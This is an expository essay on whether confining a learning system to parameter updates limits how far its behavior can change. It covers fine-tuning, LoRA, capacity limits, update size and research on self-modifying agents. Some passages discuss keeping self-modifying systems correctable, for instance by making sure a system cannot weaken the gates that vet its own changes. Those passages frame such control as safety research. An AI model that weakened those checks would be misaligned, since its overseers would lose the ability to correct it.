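# Does Confining a Learning System to Parameter Updates Limit How Much Its Behavior Can Change?

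## What it means to allow only parameter updates, and why that seems safe

Most current AI systems are built around a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Engineers choose the order of the arithmetic. A training process then adjusts the numbers used in it, called parameters or weights, until the outputs come close to what the engineers want. There are often many billions of these parameters. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines machine learning as the process of optimizing parameters so that a model's behavior reflects data or experience.

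A system can keep learning after its initial training, and developers can decide what that learning may change. A narrow rule lets the system adjust only its parameters. A looser rule also lets it rewrite its program code, add parts to its network or build itself new tools. Many people feel that the narrow rule is much safer, because adjusting parameters seems less drastic than redesigning the system.

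### The parts that can change

The network's architecture is its layers, their sizes and how they connect, which together set the plan of the arithmetic. Most current general-purpose models use some version of an architecture called the transformer. Developers choose the architecture before training begins, and ordinary training doesn't change it. Changing it would mean, for example, adding a layer, or adding sub-networks and a routing mechanism that selects which of them handles each piece of text.

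A product built on a model has further parts. The context is the text a model receives when someone uses it, including instructions, examples and retrieved notes. Memory consists of files or databases that outlast a conversation and feed into later contexts. Tools are programs the model can call on, such as a search engine or a command line. The scaffold is the ordinary code, prompts, tools and memory files that turn a model into an agent, a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal. A forum explainer, *What is scaffolding?*, defines a scaffold more broadly as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine.

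*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) represents an agent system as Π = (Γ, {ψ}, {C}, {W}), where ψ is the underlying language model, C its context (prompt and memory), W its tools, and Γ the control flow that links one or more such units. The survey calls Γ the "architecture", which is confusing because Γ is part of the scaffold, while the network's own layers are part of ψ. A parameter-only rule lets the numbers in ψ change but keeps Γ and W fixed. Its effect on C is less clear. A rule can't freeze the context entirely, because every new question changes it, but it could forbid the system from keeping notes for itself.

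Some systems change both their scaffold and their weights. *SIA* (2026) describes an agent that improves itself in a loop, with one language model choosing the type of each update. The model can choose a "harness" update, which changes the scaffold but not the weights, or a training step, which changes the weights through reinforcement learning. A parameter-only rule would permit only the training steps.

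It is easy to overlook the training procedure, which covers the data, the objective that scores the model's outputs, the size of each adjustment and when to stop. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) sort 48 ways of modifying a trained model and deliberately leave changes of objective out of their list of mechanisms. They write that a new objective is highly consequential for regulators but still changes the model through a parameter update. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, by contrast, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) treat changes to update rules, schedules and stopping as a separate, "algorithmic" form of self-modification. Anyone told that a system "only updates its parameters" should therefore also ask who picks the data and the objective.

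### How a parameter update works

Let θ stand for the full list of parameters and L(θ) for the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on some training examples. The gradient ∇L has one entry for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. One step of training replaces θ with

θ' = θ − η∇L(θ)

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. In words: nudge every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and nudge hardest those that affect it most.

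A model that predicts w·x, with a single weight w, illustrates the procedure. Suppose w is 2 and the training example has x = 3 and a correct answer of 12. The model predicts 6, so the squared error is 36. The gradient of that error with respect to w is 2·3·(6 − 12) = −36. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, the new weight is 2 + 0.36 = 2.36, the new prediction is 7.08, and the squared error falls to about 24.2. Real training updates all the weights at once, many times, and practical methods rescale the gradient before applying it.

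Pre-training, the first and longest stage, starts from random weights and applies such steps using a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, usually on a small dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs prompts with the answers the developer wants, and the loss falls as the model gives those answers a higher probability.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and a person or a program scores them, so no example answers are needed. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and r is the score, then the simplest version uses the same step with L = −r·log π(y|x). This makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. Developers often add a penalty to keep the new model's outputs near the old one's. They commonly measure the distance by KL divergence,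 which is the sum over all possible outputs of P(y)·log(P(y)/Q(y)), where P and Q are the two models' probabilities. It is zero when the models assign the same probabilities. If P answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and Q answers "yes" 50% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes fine-tuning cheaper. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds:

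W' = W + AB

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If A has 8 columns and B has 8 rows, training adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in A and B, about 0.4% as many as W holds.

Afdideh and colleagues count adding two matrices, A and B, as a parameter update, while Wang and colleagues list adapters of this type among expansions of what a model can represent. The arithmetic supports calling it a parameter update. The product AB has the same shape as the weight matrix W, so a developer can add it to W permanently, leaving a network with exactly the original layers but different weights.

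### The argument for the intuition

The intuition comes up mostly in passing, in discussions of whether an AI should be able to edit its own source code, and a full written case for it is hard to find. The argument below is a reconstruction, made as strong as its parts allow.

Allowing only parameter updates seems safe partly because the architecture stays fixed. A network with a set number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation in each pass, whatever its weights. If a behavior needs more computation than the architecture allows, no change to the weights will produce it, and an engineer can in principle work this out before training starts. A program that can rewrite itself is limited only by what the computer can run.

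The steps are also small. A network's output probabilities vary continuously with its weights, so a slight enough adjustment alters any given probability only slightly. In program text, by contrast, deleting one character may cause a check that used to block a payment to let it through, and there is no halfway version of that edit. Small steps give overseers time to test the model every few hundred steps and stop training if a score gets worse.

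No new code runs either. Before and after an update, the same program multiplies tables of numbers of the same shape, so a security team that has reviewed the program can keep relying on that review. New weights cannot by themselves open a network connection or grant access to a file. Afdideh and colleagues note that new routing logic, by contrast, can alter a program's control flow even where the original parameters behave as before, and that the distinction may matter when lawyers ask whether someone has made a "substantial modification" under the EU's AI Act.

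Developers can also restore old weights, because they save copies, called checkpoints, during training. The US telecommunications agency NTIA counts weights from intermediate checkpoints among the standard types of model weights. Copying the old file over the new one restores the earlier model exactly. Version control restores old code just as exactly, so this is an advantage of weight updates only where a self-rewriting program has also altered settings and tools that nobody backed up.

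Together, these points describe a system that has a known upper limit, changes in small steps within a reviewed program, and can be rolled back. This is a respectable engineering argument, and some of it is true. Critics mostly dispute the inferences people draw from it.

The claim about code is the easiest to challenge. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) opens by stating that the weight matrix of a neural network "is its program". On this view, the fixed code is only an interpreter, and new weights are new software for it to run. The paper's own network also keeps changing its weights while it operates, so it can in principle learn how to learn without any change to its code. A defender can answer that the interpreter still confines the program, because the network outputs only numbers whatever its weights are. That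 answer works for a network on its own, but it is much weaker for an agent whose scaffold executes the commands the model writes, because the weights then determine which commands run.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) warns against picturing fine-tuning as a thin layer on top of a neutral core, saying that this picture encourages "wishful thinking about reversibility". A developer who kept the old checkpoint can still restore it, but the warning applies to anyone who hopes to remove one unwanted effect of fine-tuning and keep the rest. Restoring a checkpoint also doesn't undo actions the changed model has already taken.

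Some writers have nearly the opposite intuition and worry most about changes to weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on systems that keep updating while in use, considers the risks much more severe when updates are unbounded and inscrutable, and gives weight-based rather than text-based updates as an example. People can read a memory file and delete a line, but they can't do that with a billion slightly altered numbers. The essay allows that weight updates might become interpretable. A companion piece, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, favors designs that let humans edit the memories directly. Similarly, according to *What is scaffolding?*, the company Conjecture works on scaffolded systems partly because it believes they are safer than simply making language models larger.

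Some people trust parameter updates because the system's structure stays stable, while others distrust them because it is hard to read what has changed, and both can be right about the same system.

### Four meanings of "bounded"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "bounded", which people on both sides use for at least four properties. These are easier to tell apart in a hypothetical case, where an insurance company fine-tunes its customer-service assistant every week on recent conversations but never changes the architecture or the scaffold. In what sense are the changes to the assistant bounded?

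One sense of "bounded" concerns the range of behavior. A system's reachable set is everything it can be brought to do by the changes it is allowed to make, which here means every behavior that some setting of the assistant's weights would produce. The range is usefully bounded if the behaviors the company fears lie outside that set. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* uses a similar sense when it calls updates unbounded if the system "can drift arbitrarily far" from the tested version.

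Wang and colleagues prove a related theorem about when a self-modifying learner keeps the standard guarantee that enough examples, whatever their source, will lead it to rules that also work on new cases. It keeps this guarantee if and only if there is a finite cap on the capacity of all the model families it can reach. They measure capacity by VC dimension, the largest number of data points that a family can label in every possible way. For a common type of network with W parameters, VC dimension is bounded by a quantity proportional to W·log W, so a network of fixed size automatically meets this condition. This is an advantage of a fixed architecture, but a system that rewrites its own structure under a size limit also meets the condition. The guarantee also concerns how reliably a learner generalizes from data, so a model that has reliably learned a harmful rule would satisfy it.

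People may instead mean a limit on how much each update changes the system. The company could limit the change in the weights by capping the Euclidean distance between this week's weights and last week's. Or it could limit the change in behavior on a set of test questions by capping the KL divergence between the two versions' answers. Neither cap alone determines how much the assistant can change in a year, because small changes can add up. If each update moves the weights by at most ε, then N updates can move them by as much as N·ε.

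Regulation contains a rough version of this idea. According to Afdideh and colleagues, the European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models use a threshold of one-third of the original training compute in judging modifications. Compute is easy to count, but it measures the effort put into a change rather than how much behavior changes. Afdideh and colleagues also report an objection from Hacker and Holweg that techniques such as editing single facts inside a model can substantially alter its behavior with negligible compute.

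A third property is confinement to the trained task. The company wants better answers about claims, and it assumes that the assistant's answers about medicine, or its willingness to deceive a customer, will stay the same. The update rule doesn't guarantee this, because it can change any parameter that affects the loss, whatever else that parameter does. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that safety training is stored in the same weights that later learning alters, with no separation between "safety weights" and "capability weights". Training on one task can therefore affect behavior on others, and experiments are needed to determine how often this happens and how severe it is.

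Lastly, "bounded" may mean that the change can be predicted before the update is made. Predictability and size vary separately. If the company retrains its assistant to answer in Portuguese, nearly every output will change, and everyone involved will have known that in advance. An update that changes only one answer in ten thousand may still be a bad surprise if nobody could have said which answer it would be. The US Food and Drug Administration relies on predictability when it lets medical device makers specify future changes to a model in advance, in what it calls a predetermined change control plan. The approach requires makers to be able to describe a change and its likely effects before they train. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits which found that submissions to the agency persistently left out technical details a reviewer would need to evaluate a model's reliability and the changes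 to it.

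## Working out what a fixed architecture rules out

For a very small network, it is possible to list the entire reachable set and see exactly what the architecture excludes. Take a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is either 0 or 1. The unit outputs 1 when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > b

and outputs 0 otherwise. Training may change the two weights and the threshold b, which is also a parameter, but nothing else.

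### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose the inputs record whether each of two managers has approved a payment, and an output of 1 releases the money. With both weights at 1 and b at 1.5, the sum passes the threshold only if both managers approved, so the unit computes AND. Lowering b to 0.5 makes one approval enough, which is OR. Changing both weights to −1 and b to −1.5 reverses all four answers of AND. The sum is then 0 with no approvals, −1 with one and −2 with two, and only −2 is below the threshold, so the unit releases the money unless both managers approved.

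No setting makes the unit pay out only when exactly one manager approved, a function called XOR. To output 0 with no approvals, the unit needs b ≥ 0. To output 1 for either approval alone, it needs w₁ > b and w₂ > b, so w₁ + w₂ > 2b ≥ b. But to output 0 when both approved, it needs w₁ + w₂ ≤ b, which is a contradiction. A similar argument rules out the opposite function, which pays out only when both managers approved or neither did. The unit can produce the other 14 of the 16 possible ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to the four input pairs.

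It is therefore provable that training can never make the unit compute XOR. If the four input pairs are the corners of a square, the unit can only draw one straight line and pay out on one side of it, while XOR requires paying out at two opposite corners and not at the other two. This limit doesn't depend on whether a function is harmful. The owners of a payment system have more reason to fear the reversed AND, and changing three numbers is enough to produce it.

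As the number of inputs grows, a single unit can compute a smaller share of the possible functions. It can compute 104 of the 256 functions of three inputs, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four. Adding units lets a network compute more functions. Suppose two hidden units sit between the two inputs and the output unit, with one computing OR and the other AND. The output unit computes XOR if it gives OR a weight of 1 and AND a weight of −1, with a threshold of 0.5. Reversing the signs of both weights and setting the threshold to −0.5 gives the opposite function. For any of the other 14 functions of two inputs, one hidden unit can compute the function and the output unit can pass on the result. This architecture, which has nine parameters, therefore rules out no function of two inputs.

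### What training from scratch already demonstrates

Nobody can list the reachable set of a large language model, but its training history gives a lower bound on how wide the set is. At the start of pre-training, the network has random weights and produces gibberish. By the end of training, parameter updates alone have enabled the same architecture to answer legal questions and write software.

The same holds for every other model anyone could train with that architecture. If one company uses it for a programming assistant and another uses it for a program that writes scam emails, both models are in the reachable set of either company's network. A buyer who is told that an assistant "can only update its parameters" should therefore take little comfort from it, because the assistant could still change as much as these two models differ.

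Pre-training uses enormous amounts of data and computation, while a company that fine-tunes its assistant every week has a tiny budget. In that case, the budget limits how much the assistant can change, and the company should state and enforce that limit as a budget. Fine-tuning does, however, start from the capable model, so it doesn't have to repeat the learning that began from random weights.

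Even if some weights would produce a behavior, training might never find them. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) distinguishes, for its own theorems, between proving that suitable weights exist and showing that a model can learn them. We can be sure that a fixed architecture rules out a behavior only if no weights can express it, because then no training can teach it. For large networks, the known limits of this sort concern storage and computation.

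### How much a network can store

A network can't hold more information than its weights have room for. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) explains that the number of bits needed to represent a model can be estimated by multiplying the number of parameters by the bits needed for each. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes.

A fixed architecture rules out nearly every conceivable function. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions of n yes-or-no inputs, so specifying an arbitrary one takes 2ⁿ bits. With 37 inputs, that is about 137 billion bits, more than the model has. But almost all of the functions it cannot represent are patternless tables of ones and zeros, which nobody would want to compute or have reason to fear.

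In practice, models store much less than their weights have room for. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained models on random data, which contain no pattern to learn, so anything a model retained had to be memorized. Memorization leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar experiment with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a family of small transformers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a third figure, about 2 bits, from work on synthetic facts. The number evidently depends on the setup. If these rates carried over to the model with 7 billion parameters, it could memorize between 0.7 and 3.2 gigabytes.

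*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters. On that estimate, no amount of training could fit the whole database into a 7-billion-parameter model, although it could still look facts up if its scaffold includes a search tool.

The limit doesn't protect against a harmful rule, because such a rule can be very short. "Tell customers who mention a lawyer that their claim has expired" is 64 characters long, or 512 bits as plain text. A network wouldn't store the rule as text, but comparing 512 bits with billions of bits gives an idea of the scale.

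### How much a network can compute

A transformer writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes one forward pass, a single run through all the layers, and the number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions.

Researchers measure this limit by comparing transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, where depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The circuits may use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, and the number of gates may grow only polynomially (for example, as n²) with the input length n. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains how to build a small circuit that reproduces each part of each layer, then join these circuits in order. Majority gates are needed because some layers average information from all n positions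 in the text. The number of layers is fixed, so the combined circuit has the same depth however long the input is. So a transformer that answers immediately, using numbers whose precision grows in proportion to log n, can solve only problems in TC⁰. The construction works for any weights, so training can't remove this limit.

One problem that may lie outside TC⁰ is working out where five cups end up after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. This seems to require following the instructions in order, and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that, under a standard conjecture, no constant-depth transformer can do it for lists of every length if it must answer immediately. *Let Me Think!* (2025) makes a similar argument about deciding whether two points in a network are connected.

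Both examples depend on unproved conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has shown TC⁰ to be smaller than the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Recent progress hasn't settled this. In November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, which shows that a certain polynomial has no efficient formula built from additions and multiplications. According to complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the result provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

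Another of Fortnow's posts, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), explains why such proofs are so hard. One famous problem is to find a large group of people on a social network who are all friends with each other. To prove that no efficient method exists, one would have to show, among other things, that "every possible set of weights would fail". An engineer who wants to prove that a large network can't produce some behavior faces the same kind of task. Four inequalities were enough for the payment unit, but there is usually no known way to prove this for a network with billions of weights.

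Some limits have been proved. If the precision of its numbers stays constant as the input grows, a transformer that answers immediately can't decide, for strings of every length, whether more than half the bits are ones. But the theorem doesn't give a length at which a particular model must fail, so the model might still count correctly up to any length its users will ever need.

The computational limit also loosens when a model writes out intermediate steps, a practice known as chain of thought. In the cup problem, the model can write down the position of every cup after each instruction, so that each new pass has only one rearrangement to work out. Kolaitis and Sengupta summarize how the power of idealized transformers grows with the number of steps:

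- If the number of steps grows only like log n, the transformer still can't solve anything outside TC⁰.
- If it can grow polynomially, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.
- With no limit on steps, it can run any program at all.

The proof of the last result has the transformer simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The transformer has nowhere to store the tape, so it outputs a record of what the machine does at each step. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, it adds up the machine's past movements to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol written then.

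Most current language models write out steps in this way. Anyone who relies on a computational limit must therefore also limit how much the model can write, and that limit is often a setting in ordinary code. Real models can read only a finite amount of text at once, so none can run every program in a single context. A scaffold can continue the work by saving notes and starting a fresh context.

Changing the architecture can add abilities that a few written steps don't. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) compares transformers whose number of layers grows like log n with fixed-depth transformers that write a number of steps growing like log n. The deeper ones can decide whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links, a problem that is probably outside TC⁰, while the fixed-depth ones stay within TC⁰. Fixing the number of layers therefore makes a real difference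 here, as long as the written reasoning is also kept short.

### What bounded capacity guarantees

The best formal support for trusting a fixed architecture comes from learning theory. A learner needs enough examples for its performance on them to be a reliable guide to new cases, and how many it needs depends on the VC dimension of the family of rules it chooses from.

Three of the payment unit's input pairs are no approvals, the first manager only, and the second manager only. There are eight ways to label these three pairs with zeros and ones, and the unit can produce all eight by changing its settings. With all four pairs, it can produce only 14 of the 16 possible labelings. Its VC dimension, the largest number of points it can label in every possible way, is therefore 3. Adding the hidden layer raises the VC dimension to 4.

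A family that can fit any labels at all will fit random ones too, so a good fit reveals little about new cases. The standard bound makes this precise. With m independent examples and a family of VC dimension K, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ: for every rule in the family, the error on the examples differs from the true error by at most about

√((K + log(1/δ)) / m)

up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, a learner with K = 10 needs about 1,300 examples to bring the difference down to 10 percentage points with 95% probability. With K = 1,000 it needs about 100,000.

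Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, apply this theory to systems that modify themselves. Their example is a learner that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial of degree d. Ordinary training changes only the polynomial's coefficients. Such a polynomial can change sign at most d times, so the VC dimension is d + 1. The learner may also choose between several update rules, such as gradient descent, which changes how it searches the family of polynomials but not what the family contains. It may also raise d by one whenever this improves its score on the data it has.

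A polynomial of degree 19 can perfectly fit any labels on 20 examples at different points, even labels assigned by coin flips. If the degree d can keep rising, capacity grows without limit, even though each increase can look sensible, and no number of examples is enough to guarantee performance on new ones. Setting a maximum d in advance preserves the guarantee.

Wang and colleagues' theorem shows that a cap of this kind is both necessary and sufficient. The cap must apply to the union of all the families that the system could reach by its own method of choosing changes. If this union has a finite VC dimension, the standard bound applies to every rule in it at once. Otherwise, the union can fit arbitrarily large sets of examples with any labels, so no sample size works for every source.

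If a learner can switch between families of rules, the cap on VC dimension has to apply to all the families combined, not just to each one separately. A family with a single rule has VC dimension 0, because it can't label even one point both ways. But if a learner can swap that rule for any other, the combined family contains every rule, even though the learner never holds more than one at a time.

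The paper sorts self-modifications along five axes. Representational changes affect which rules the learner can express. Architectural changes, such as adding a layer, matter for the theorem only through the rules they make available. Algorithmic changes affect the update rule or its schedule. Substrate changes affect the underlying machine and its memory. Metacognitive changes affect how the system decides which other changes to accept. Ordinary parameter learning is the classical case, in which the family of rules is fixed from the start, and it falls on none of these axes.

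For systems that do change their structure, Wang and colleagues propose a two-gate rule. The capacity gate accepts a change only if the new family lies inside a reference family of limited VC dimension, which someone must fix in advance. The validation gate requires the error on separate test data to fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the most that a measured error can differ from the true one and τ is the improvement demanded. If the old version has a measured error of 12%, ε is 1 percentage point and τ is half a point, the new version must score 9.5% or better. Its true error is then at most 10.5%, while the old version's is at least 11%, so the true error falls by at least half a point. Because every accepted change must lower the true error by at least this much, a system that starts at 11% and can't go below 1% can make at most 20 changes.

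A fixed network passes the capacity gate automatically if the reference family includes everything the network can express. A system that rewrites itself needs a reliable way to calculate the capacity of anything it might build, and Wang and colleagues say that finding one that still works when several kinds of change combine is an open problem. Avoiding this problem is a practical advantage of allowing only parameter updates. The guarantee also depends on the system being unable to weaken the gates, which is easier to arrange if it can't edit any code.

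The theorem limits only how much data a learner needs to generalize, not which behaviors it can reach. In the payment example, AND and its reverse belong to the same family, so the same VC dimension applies to both, and the learner will learn whichever one matches the labels.

For large models, even the guarantee about data is of little practical use. If a model with W = 7 billion parameters has a capacity of around W·log W, the formula requires more than 10 trillion labeled examples to bring the difference down to 10 percentage points. No company fine-tuning an assistant has anything close to that. Large networks often generalize well with far less data, and Wang and colleagues make clear that they aren't claiming otherwise, but a finite VC dimension doesn't explain that success. The theorem also assumes independent examples from an unchanging source, whereas people change how they write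 to a deployed assistant.

In their later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that a safe system must stay "teachable", meaning that human corrections can still change its behavior in general and not just in the corrected cases. They suggest that this requires the system's capacity to stay small relative to the number of corrections. The theorem doesn't establish that, because a system can lose a worst-case guarantee and still be able to learn. If losing the guarantee did prevent learning, the argument would also count against fixed networks, since a network with billions of parameters already has far more capacity than any set of corrections could match. The paper also acknowledges that systems that don't modify themselves can lose plasticity, which means they become worse at learning from new experience. Parameter updates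 alone can therefore make a network harder to correct.

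## Judging an update by its size

A model with a fixed architecture can still produce a very wide range of behavior, so the argument that parameter updates limit behavioral change depends largely on the size of each update. If the weights have barely moved since developers tested a model, it seems reasonable to expect the model to behave much as it did in the tests. This is provably true for small enough updates, but it is hard to know how small they must be and to choose what to measure.

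### What continuity guarantees

Let f(θ) be one output of the model on a fixed input, such as the probability that an insurance assistant approves a particular claim. Let u be the list of changes that an update makes to the weights, and let ‖u‖ be its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If f never changes faster than K per unit of distance anywhere between the old weights and the new ones, then

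|f(θ + u) − f(θ)| ≤ K‖u‖

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz bound and K a Lipschitz constant. If K were 2 and an update had length 0.01, the probability of approval could change by at most 2 percentage points. This guarantee would be useful because it would cover every update of that length, whatever data produced it.

In deep networks, K is usually far too large for the bound to help. Layers multiply their inputs, so every later layer can magnify the effect of a change to an early weight. Suppose each of 30 layers can stretch its input by up to a factor of 3. A bound that allows for the worst case at every layer then contains a factor of 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion. For an update of length 0.001, the bound on the change in probability would be about 200 billion, which is useless because a probability can't change by more than 1.

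Real layers rarely all stretch the same signal by the maximum amount, so a model's typical sensitivity is much lower than the worst case. An engineer can measure the sensitivity at the current weights by computing the gradient of f, but that measurement covers only one input and one setting of the weights, and the gradient can be much larger a short distance away. Bounding the sensitivity over a whole region of weights takes a separate calculation.

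### Random changes and trained ones

Much of people's experience with small weight changes comes from changes that aren't meant to alter a model's behavior. For example, software often rounds weights to a shorter number format to save memory and time. One common format, BF16, uses 16 bits per number and keeps only two or three significant digits. Rounding to BF16 shifts nearly every weight slightly, and models still work.

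Training can change a model's output far more than random noise of the same length, because its steps are not in random directions. For a very short step u in the weights, an output f changes by about ‖∇f‖·‖u‖·cos α, where α is the angle between u and the gradient of f. The cosine is 1 for a step along the gradient, but typically around 1/√n in size for a random step in n dimensions, which is almost perpendicular to the gradient when n is large. For a model with 7 billion weights, √n is about 84,000, so a step along the gradient changes the output about 84,000 times as much as a typical random step of equal length. Real training follows the gradient of a loss over many examples, so its advantage for any single output is smaller. Even so, a developer who adds random noise to the weights and sees no harm has learned very little about what training could do.

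Measurements by Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* show how small training steps can be. A weight must move by roughly 1/256 of its size to change its BF16 value, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. At the learning rate they used for reinforcement learning, one step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so most weights move less in a single step than rounding alone can move them. Yet the five models they trained this way on math problems all finished improving within 400 steps. Even a weight pushed in the same direction at all 400 steps would have moved by only about 0.0012.

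### Learning mathematics from 26 bytes

Another way to measure an update is to count its trainable parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) investigates how low this count can go. Ordinary LoRA has a high minimum because even its thinnest matrices have as many entries as the network is wide. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that minimum is about 3 million trainable parameters.

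Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces each chosen weight matrix W with

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that splits W into separate patterns and ranks them by strength. They describe only the strongest few patterns (two in the main experiments). Each P is a small, fixed matrix of random numbers. Training adjusts only v₁ to vᵤ, which determine how to recombine the strong patterns. Many weight matrices can share the same v's, which reduces the total for the whole network to 13 trained numbers, or even one.

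At 2 bytes each, 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, while the sentence "Tell customers who mention a lawyer that their claim has expired" takes up 64. But each of the 13 numbers moves a huge number of weights together, so the update can alter every entry of every matrix it touches. Having only 13 numbers doesn't limit how far those entries move.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 math word problems. They rewarded it whenever its final answer was exactly right. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% when they trained 13 parameters and to 95% when they trained 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

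They also trained the model on harder problems and tested it on six math benchmarks. They report an average score of 40.3 without training, 50.1 after training 13 numbers, 53.2 after training 196, and 55.2 after training all 7.6 billion. On these figures, training 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the gain from full training.

The 91% and 83% on GSM8K both start from a baseline of 76%, which Morris and colleagues give in their text. Their table of six benchmarks gives 88.2% for GSM8K before training, and the average of 40.3 includes that higher figure. They took the table's untrained and fully trained rows from Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, where both rows describe the base model Qwen-2.5-7B. Morris and colleagues trained the Instruct version, which its developers had already fine-tuned on instructions. The averages of 40.3 and 50.1 therefore come from different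 starting models.

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the released Instruct version scored 91.6% on GSM8K and 75.5% on the MATH benchmark. The model with 13 trained numbers scored almost the same, with 91.8% on GSM8K and 74.6% on a set of 500 MATH problems. These scores depend on the prompt and on how the test extracts an answer, so part of the apparent gain may come from the model learning to answer in the format the test requires. The comparison between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning is safer, because both started from the same model, which scored 76%.

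Morris and colleagues offer a hypothesis about why reinforcement learning needs so few numbers. In supervised fine-tuning, nothing marks which features of a worked solution matter, so the model uses capacity to learn the writer's phrasing as well as the mathematics. In reinforcement learning, all the useful information is in the scores. If the model writes k answers to a problem and each is either right or wrong, the scores contain at most k bits. The model also writes new answers each time, so features unrelated to correctness tend to cancel out, while useful features are rewarded repeatedly.

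The argument explains the direction of the difference better than its size. The GSM8K run used four answers per problem and went through the data three times, so the scores could have carried up to 90,000 bits, compared with the 208 bits the update holds.

Part of the explanation may also be that the model already had enough mathematical knowledge and training only had to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer. Morris and colleagues favor this account, though whether such training creates an ability or reveals one is a separate question. *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar explanation for its own result, in which LoRA and reinforcement learning raised a small model's score on a 30-problem competition from 7 correct answers to 13. Reproducing the paper's best model costs about $9, including the tests, so a cap on spending wouldn't have prevented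 the change either.

If this account is right, the effect of a small update depends heavily on what the model already contains. Morris and colleagues found differences between models that fit this explanation. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get within 5% of their best performance. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models, and Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers. A size limit that keeps changes modest in one model might therefore allow large changes in another. All of these results come from math problems, and Morris and colleagues caution that they may not carry over to other fields.

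### Counting the weights that changed

An auditor who has the old and new weight files can count how many weights differ. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this for published models in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, treating a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning.

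An update that leaves most of a model's weights unchanged can still change its behavior a lot. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one of the models Mukherjee and colleagues examined, learned to reason at length through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Training left 86% of its 671 billion weights unchanged, so about 94 billion changed. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that changing fewer weights may help explain why reinforcement learning preserves a model's earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does.

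The changed weights were also spread across nearly all the layers. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated the rank of the change to each matrix in four models, and the average was more than 99% of the maximum. The changes could therefore affect almost every direction of a layer's input, whereas LoRA confines them to a few. When the researchers repeated two training runs with all but the previously changed weights frozen, they got nearly the same models, with equal or slightly better test scores.

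The count of changed weights also depends on the number format. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% kept the same BF16 value from one step to the next because their updates were too small to change the rounded value. They cite an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues in which updates were no longer sparse when training used only 32-bit numbers.

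Training software commonly keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small updates accumulate until they are large enough to change the rounded values. An auditor who compares the rounded files after every step would see little change each time and could underestimate how much the model will change.

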